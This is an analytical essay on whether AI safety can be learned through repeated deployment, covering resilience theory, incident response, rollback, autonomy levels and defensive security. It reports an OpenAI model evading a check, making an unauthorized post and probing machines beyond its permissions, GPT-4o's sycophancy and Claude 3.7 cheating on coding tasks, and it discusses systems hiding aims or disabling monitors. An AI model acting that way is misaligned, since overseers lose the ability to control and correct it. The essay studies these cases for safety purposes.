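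Resilience depends on trial and error. Wildavsky thought many of his opponents wanted "trial without error", a rule that people may try something new only if it is guaranteed to do no harm. He attacked this rule in *Trial Without Error* (1979), just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, arguing that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and people find the faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

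Prevention also uses up money and skilled people that society will need when something unexpected happens. Possible harms vastly outnumber those that have occurred, so much of the spending can go toward harms that never happen. Wildavsky's slogan was "richer is safer". *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, includes one of his examples. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, a much poorer city, killed far more.

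A ban can push people from a familiar hazard to an unfamiliar one. In an example on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use leads manufacturers to switch to a substitute they know much less about. Costly precautions can also drive out small firms and leave society dependent on a few large organizations that all respond to trouble in the same way. Wildavsky thought accidents would then become rarer, but a surprise would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

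These arguments rest on what he called the rule of sacrifice, the idea that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. An economy survives when some companies go bankrupt, and other companies learn from their failures. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book and several others, the sociologist James Short (1990) points out that backups and competitors protect the whole only if they fail independently, and that in large, tightly connected systems one failure can set off the next.

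### When Wildavsky accepted prevention

According to Short, Wildavsky still preferred prevention when people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, makes the requirement more exact. People need to know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse.

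Nobody can predict in detail how a superintelligent system would fail, so this test seems to favor the many-try view. The one-try side also thinks people know very little, but concludes that they should stop. The test doesn't measure whether anyone could recover from a mistake, and resilience is a sensible response to ignorance only if somebody will be left with the means to respond.

Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered that case in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then need, they wrote, to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". They also warned that there is no limit to the nightmares people can imagine, and that preparing for all of them would exhaust the resources needed for the few real ones.

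In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. He opposed a ban on nuclear power but said he would want to limit it if it threatened to dominate the energy industry, because a country should not depend on a single source. His theory therefore allows for preventing an AI takeover, if someone can show that it is among the most dangerous evils.

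Short mainly criticizes Wildavsky's evidence. Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer while it keeps adopting new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that governments deserve some of the credit, because they monitored public health and acted early. He also doubts that companies' short-term interests lead them to learn honestly from their errors. And he raises the possibility that damage to the biosphere could pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, which a long record of improvement can't rule out.

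### The argument applied to AI

OpenAI adopted a similar position in 2025. Its statement on safety describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI writes that when progress is continuous in this way, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing each system shows the company how people misuse it and gives society time to adapt before the next one. OpenAI says people saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety or as a chance to learn, depending on whether they expected progress to be sudden or gradual.

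Gradual progress is only the first step in the argument. The full case has five premises:

1. AI systems become more capable in many small steps.
2. Each dangerous kind of failure appears first in systems too weak to do irreparable harm.
3. People notice these failures and work out what caused them.
4. The damage is limited, so people remain able to correct the mistake.
5. The early failures resemble later ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

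The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is also the one Yudkowsky most directly denies. Even if the other four are all true of today's chatbots and agents, developers could still end up with excellent fixes for problems that no longer matter.

Even if most fixes carry over from earlier systems to a very powerful one, a catastrophic flaw may remain. Suppose the powerful system could fail in ten catastrophic ways, and for each there is a 90 per cent chance that developers met it earlier and fixed it permanently. If these chances are independent, the probability that no catastrophic failure remains is only about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. Someone on the many-try side would object that a remaining flaw need not be fatal, because monitors or other defenses could contain it. That is fair, but the defenses would have to work against a system more capable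 than any they have been used on.

OpenAI is more cautious about the fifth premise than its best-known sentence suggests. It describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms. For models too risky to release, it suggests releasing only the tools or technologies they have developed. OpenAI thus generally expects to learn from deployment, but accepts that some systems may be too dangerous to deploy.

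### A last try after many

The many-try side can also object to the word "first" in "first critical try". A system that disempowered humanity would come after many weaker ones, some of which would probably have attempted something similar and failed. Humanity would therefore have had many chances to learn before its last try.

Having many tries is reassuring if early attempts to seize power are likely to fail and give people warning, as they could in Carlsmith's succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the one before. Suppose each generation makes one attempt, and the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and doubles with each generation. The first attempt then has a 99 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that the first three all fail is about 93 per cent. People would almost certainly get one warning and would probably get several.

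Most of this protection disappears if the systems wait. If no system makes an attempt until it has a 50% chance of succeeding, then half the time the first attempt anyone sees will succeed, and there will be no second try. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that failures appear early, and a system that deliberately hides its aims would make that premise false.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that researchers have already observed some deceptive behavior in leading models, that developers can look inside a system, and that better AI also helps people detect deception. These early sightings support the many-try view because they show that researchers can catch at least some deceptive systems while the systems are weak. But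 they don't show how many cases researchers have missed.

Calling the final system the last of many tries also doesn't make its failure any less permanent. The same system can be both the last try and the first past the threshold, and both sides could accept that.

### Gradual progress can still be too fast

In his reply to OpenAI's statement, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it assumes there will be no abrupt changes. Steady improvement in an AI system can suddenly change what it can do. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the task less than once in 100 attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent. Someone tracking the per-step score would see small gains even as the agent went from almost useless to fairly dependable.

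Even if progress is continuous, the steps may also come too quickly for developers to fix one system before they build a much more capable one. Suppose they need six months to notice a failure, find its cause and fix it. If capability doubles every year on some measure, the newest system will be about 1.4 times as capable as the one that failed by the time the fix is ready. If it doubles every two months, the newest system will be eight times as capable.

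The many-try argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that people can correct failures faster than new systems make the corrections obsolete. OpenAI's contrast between a continuous and a discontinuous world omits this premise because it concerns the size of the steps, not the time between them. Developers could make the premise true by slowing down.

### Why slow adoption might leave time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that how fast developers improve AI matters less than how fast people put it to use. They separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. They think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from use, and they expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

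For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power brought little measurable gain in productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Generative AI has spread faster by some measures, and 40 per cent of American adults were using it by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

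Adoption is slower still where mistakes are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One modern tool, built by the company Epic to predict sepsis, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who already suspected the disease.

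Driverless cars show how caution slows learning. They improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of driving much beyond the last. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved through repeated attempts, but it needed only hours because a lost game harmed nobody.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI. They expect organizations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also think companies have reason to be careful. Uber sold its driverless-car unit and General Motors closed Cruise,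 both after safety failures, while the more cautious Waymo did well.

They cite social media as a case where correction worked badly. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. In terms of the premises above, the failures were survivable, but people could not agree on their causes.

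The deeper disagreement with the one-try side is over whether people can limit the power of capable AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think restricted access, monitoring and defenses outside the model can stop systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky expects that effort to fail, so he thinks everything depends on a powerful system's goals. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no system ever gains the decisive advantage that makes a try critical.

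They leave military AI out of their analysis and concede that if adoption is very rapid, regulators could be too late to intervene. When they wrote, they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in high-stakes work.

### What the pace of 2026 changes

Capability has risen quickly in 2026, partly because AI now helps to build AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with that help, which makes the sixth premise harder to satisfy. The finding does not by itself refute the argument about slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would hold however fast methods improved. A hospital may take just as long to approve a new tool even if a better model comes out every month. But their figures on working hours are from 2024, so they can't show how quickly people are adopting AI in 2026.

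AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model in their own research immediately. The waiting periods that Amodei and Westover propose would impose on these companies some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to arise naturally elsewhere.

Slow adoption also protects people mainly from the systems they choose to use. Hugging Face never gave OpenAI's agents access to the systems they broke into. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that likely targets need stronger defenses, which they want defenders to build using AI. But a hospital that takes years to adopt AI for diagnosis may take years to adopt it for security too, while attackers can use the newest model as soon as they get it.

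## Learning from incidents, rolling back and granting autonomy by stages

The many-try argument requires people to notice AI failures and correct them before much more capable systems arrive. The usual method is a loop:

1. Limited release: the developer gives the system to a small group, such as its own staff.
2. Monitoring: people and programs watch what the system does.
3. Detection: a user, employee or monitor flags a failure.
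4. Pause or rollback: the developer suspends access or returns to an earlier version.
5. Diagnosis: the developer looks for the cause.
6. New test: the developer turns the failure into a test and repairs the system until it passes.
7. Wider release: the developer restores access, then extends it to more people or more tasks.

Learning from incidents works only if a recoverable failure gives a warning before an irrecoverable one happens. Suppose 1 per cent of failures are irrecoverable and failures are independent. If monitoring detects 90 per cent of recoverable failures, the chance that an irrecoverable failure comes before the first warning is about 1 per cent. If it detects only 10 per cent, the chance is about 9 per cent. Better monitoring therefore lowers the risk, even though it doesn't make any failure easier to reverse.

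*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a similar process from cybersecurity and adds a preparation stage, in which the developer decides what would trigger a response, who has the authority to act, and what customers will use if the model is withdrawn. Short of shutting the model down, the developer can block certain users, limit the number of requests, remove a feature or forbid high-stakes uses.

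In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Customers' agents suddenly become much more useful, including to people trying to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. The danger came from a change in how people could use the model, so tests of the original release could easily have missed it.

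### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI went through the whole loop with the long-running model that it paused during internal use in 2026. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying. The model spent an hour finding a way to make its unauthorized public post. It was following the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a public post, instead of OpenAI's.

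In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem, and disguised what it was doing when a check blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged single actions could miss the purpose of the sequence. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding the check, which made its intention easy to establish, but developers can't count on every model to write down its intentions.

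In its diagnosis, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on tests based on the incidents led to safer behavior in use. When the new whole-session monitor pauses the model, the user can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

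The safeguards still missed some misbehavior when OpenAI replayed the earlier sessions. The model once started a second session with looser permissions than it needed. It also explored machines it had no good reason to enter, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In a third case, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. The command did no damage only because it failed, so OpenAI's low severity rating is less convincing if severity depends on what the model attempted.

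In its account, OpenAI gave no figure for how much more misbehavior the safeguards caught, and noted that replaying a session doesn't always reproduce the misbehavior. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, but it published the account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The long-horizon model had few users when it misbehaved. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

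OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline, and The Decoder (2025) adds how the rollback ended:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reached all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm |
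| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback was complete for free users, with paying users to follow later that day |

OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. But people often like flattery, so sycophancy could itself raise the trial's main measure of success. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. A limited release can give false reassurance if the developer measures the wrong thing.

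OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, did harm in combination. One change rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future launches over behavior problems, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment.

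The rollback was quick because OpenAI controlled the model and still had the earlier version. But the rollback could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. If one weekly user in 100,000 had made a serious mistake because of the update, that would be 5,000 people.

### Bumpers

On 23 April 2025, the day before OpenAI began releasing its update, Anthropic published Samuel Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*. Bowman compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. His version of the loop takes place mostly before release.

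Developers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. They might examine its internal workings and try to provoke bad behavior. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Monitoring after release would provide another safeguard. If the model kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why alignment seemed so hard.

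The plan depends on the warning signs stopping after a fairly small number of attempts, and on a model that no longer produces them being very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it is not certain of either hypothesis. Bowman accepts that the plan largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. He doesn't expect alignment theory to be ready in time to provide them.

As with any test, a pass means less after repeated attempts, but more bumpers help. Suppose each bumper misses a misaligned model 20 per cent of the time, the bumpers fail independently, and every attempt produces a misaligned model. With two bumpers, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 34 per cent. With six, the chance is only about 6 per cent even after a thousand attempts. Bowman similarly thinks that a full set of excellent bumpers might survive thousands of attempts, while two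 or three could fail after a handful. A model that worked against the bumpers could make them fail together. He also expects both hypotheses to weaken once systems reason much better than people.

Anthropic used part of this loop on Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and reduced the problem by changing the training. The model still took shortcuts, but Anthropic judged it worth releasing. In a later case, a fault survived fairly substantial safety training. According to Bowman, the cause was at least partly a typo in a configuration file, which left out training data the team had prepared for the purpose. More safety training alone might have hidden the fault and left the typo undiscovered.

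Developers also need to know whether the bumpers work. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that concealed its sabotage would be harder to catch.

Diagnosis can take a long time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed independently, judged that the models Anthropic had in use in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. The work took six months and drew on hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Studying real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, but a company releasing a new model every few months could not wait six months for each analysis.

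### Levels of autonomy

A developer can also limit the damage from a failure by limiting what an AI agent may do without asking. Engineers have long used scales for this, first for remotely operated undersea vehicles and later for driverless cars. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels based on the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
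|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs approval for an important action | Approve, refuse or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

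Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from an agent's ability. On their scale, a developer can keep a very capable agent at level 2 and safely let a simple program that only does calculations run alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, whose top level lets an agent delegate limited authority to other agents. Delegation deserves its own level because a user who has approved one agent may not know how many others it will delegate to.

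### Evidence for more freedom

Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent acts at that level and no higher, and the certifying body would run its own private tests. The certificate would apply to one set of tools in one setting, so a developer that gave the agent access to a database would have to renew it.

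In the test they propose, the agent first works alone. If it falls short of a set score, a user gives it a little help, then more in each round until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. The test measures competence, but an agent can complete a task alone by doing something its user would have forbidden, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did.

Whether an agent is given more autonomy should depend partly on its record at its current level. The record would show how often people had to correct the agent, how serious its mistakes were and whether monitors caught them. Establishing that an agent makes at most one serious mistake in a thousand tasks takes about 3,000 trials without a serious mistake. That limit may be enough for an agent that edits drafts, but not for one that can make irreversible payments thousands of times a day.

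An agent's record at level 4 has the same weakness as Bob's trial as mock dictator, because a person can still refuse the agent's important actions at that level, while at level 5 nobody has to approve anything. Graduated autonomy therefore protects people better against incompetence than against deception.

### How much freedom users give agents

Users often decide how much autonomy to give an agent without a formal test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went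 wrong.

A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic thinks its models could handle more freedom than users give them, and cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is a weak reason for more freedom, because the model succeeded only half the time and its failures had no consequences. Anthropic also warns that turn length and METR's task length are not directly comparable.

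Having users approve each action is also a poor safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86 per cent of dangerous ones, approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth. A long record of approved actions is therefore poor evidence for giving an agent more freedom.

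People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. For individual actions, Anthropic now relies by default on an automated check that blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment. The check caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask for approval again.

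These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

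### Where rollback fails

Developers can't roll back published weights or stolen copies, so O'Brien and colleagues leave models with published weights out of their framework. One company's leak can also affect another company's model. In a second invented case, users of a leaked model learn to defeat the safeguards on a rival's more capable one. The rival considers continuing to serve trusted customers, but withdraws the model completely because attackers might break into those customers' accounts. OpenAI wants people to be able to deactivate AI systems even if the systems can copy themselves, but offers only broad aims, such as remote monitoring and secure containment.

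Withdrawing a model also doesn't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI reported that six successive record-setting entries to the same public benchmark cited the long-horizon model's unauthorized post. That post leaked a useful research result and did little harm, but a leak of dangerous research would have been just as permanent.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent taking 200 actions would have about an 80 per cent chance of taking at least one. Most of them are harmless, but a developer that promises to reverse an agent's mistakes has to restrict these actions in advance.

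Withdrawing a system can do harm when people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. By 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model deeply embedded in other products, especially if customers can switch to a less careful competitor. They want contracts to permit withdrawal and customers in safety-critical work to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

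The older model may not be safe either. If people have discovered a new way to make models more capable or to defeat their safeguards, it may work on that model too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions at once, which leaves customers with fewer alternatives.

Finally, a failure can damage the means of correcting it, as the faulty update did on Viking 1. A model might disable its monitor, alter the records that investigators need, or take over the accounts used to shut it down. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping those controls on separate systems that the model cannot reach, and by making some pauses automatic. But they still need time to act. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o even though the model did not resist, and a model able to resist could use that time to prevent the rollback.

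## Making society able to absorb AI failures

Developers can't roll back every model, so people also need protection that doesn't depend on the developer. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Laboratories and regulators mostly act on the first two steps. The rest of society can act on the other three by making dangerous uses harder or more costly (avoidance), making them less likely to succeed (defence), and limiting the damage when they succeed (remedy).

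### Following one attack

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to attack a city's power grid. States have already cut power to Ukrainian cities through cyberattacks without using AI. A terrorist group may be more willing than a state to try this, because it has less reason to fear retaliation.

To avoid the attack, governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and grid operators can get better at spotting intruders waiting inside their networks. To defend against it, operators can use AI to find and patch flaws in their software, and warn each other of attacks. If the power still goes out, hospitals can run on generators while engineers who have practiced restarting the grid bring it back, and compensation schemes can spread the cost.

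Several moderate protections can combine into a strong one. If avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence stops 80 per cent of the rest, and remedies reduce the damage from those that succeed by 70 per cent, the expected damage falls to 3 per cent of what it would have been. If nobody can repair the damage, only avoidance and defence help, and one in ten potential attacks still succeeds.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to keep finding new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. This can be slow, as it was with smoking, where governments took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. But governments can also start early. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread.

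### Why governments have done so little

In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which often can't afford good defences. They also want more organizations to pay people who find and report flaws. Against biological attacks, they would concentrate on what an attacker needs besides information, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help even if the attacker did not use AI.

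Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. The lasting answer was better software, faster patching and payments for reporting flaws, rather than limits on who could use computers. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that AI could give attackers the advantage again. The precedent also covers only damage that people could repair.

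They contrast resilience with "extraordinary" government intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption because criminals might use it. The government eventually gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

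Resilience is hard for governments to build because so many people have to act. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organizations have to change how they work. The president can restrict a few AI companies without most of this, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the federal government's difficulty building resilience on vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. But that difficulty is also a problem for their own proposal, because if the government rejects restrictions and then fails to build resilience, people have neither form of protection.

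Nobody appears to have published a total for spending on resilience to AI. For climate policy, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of finance goes to adaptation, meaning preparation for the effects of climate change. The public sums for AI are scattered and fairly small, such as ARIA's £22 million for proving the security of widely used software. OpenAI has a grant programme for cybersecurity and Anthropic gives defenders early use of its models, so AI companies support some of the most visible work on a danger that their own models increase.

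### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes controls on the most advanced AI from controls on a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few companies can build them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Governments would have to watch more and more people to keep the ability from those who would misuse it.

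Toner therefore wants people to make good use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Developers can lengthen this buffer by delaying the release of open versions, and forecasters can do so by recognizing a dangerous ability before it arrives.

If forecasters warn of an ability *F* months before it first appears, and it becomes widely available *L* months after that, defenders have *L* + *F* months to prepare. Suppose a hospital network needs a year to improve its security and the ability spreads in five months. Without warning, the network would be exposed for seven months, but with seven months' warning it could be ready in time.

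Researchers estimate *L* by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used an index of general capability, while UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier general estimate and a newer one for cybersecurity.

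| Estimate | Abilities compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as a closed model from February. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks. One takes 32 steps to break into a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders. UK AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated what open models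 can do.

The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model had beaten leading American models on a test of finding known flaws. But the model trailed two of them on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, far behind on the hardest attacks, though it helped with offensive work without refusing. Defenders may therefore have less time to prepare for attackers who can find flaws cheaply than for attackers who can carry out the most difficult attacks.

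### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before it made the model public. By 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Mozilla got some of the best results. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

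Mozilla has a full-time security team, while volunteers maintain many other open-source projects. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that by late May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Outside experts who checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical found that about 91 per cent were real, but confirmed the rating for only 62 per cent.

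The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to check its claims. A later count seems to support him. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, but only 217 were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, but it took these figures from Anthropic's data.

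That works out at 0.6 per cent, but most of the findings had never reached anyone who could fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 5,100 distinct flaws on the register, so they had fixed about 4 per cent of those. The true share is probably higher, because Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the register's total. But the register recorded only 15 new fixes between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

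Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to check the possible security flaws its models find. By October, it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by hand. It now offers maintainers a tool for checking findings themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. When Anthropic announced a wider programme, it said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

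### Whether the buffer is long enough

Maintainers take about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds, according to The Indian Express. That is much shorter than any lag in the table, so one team with one flaw has plenty of time, but the number of flaws makes patching difficult. If open-weight models matched Mythos Preview four to seven months after its April release, attackers would get similar abilities between August and November. In early November, maintainers had apparently not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The lag may be longer this time, since UK AISI says its results can't predict when open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

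Users also have to install each patch. Until they do, the published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Anthropic found that leading models can now do much of the skilled work of turning a fix into an attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox fixes before users had received the update. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. An organization that takes months to install updates could therefore be in more danger after a burst of fixes than before it.

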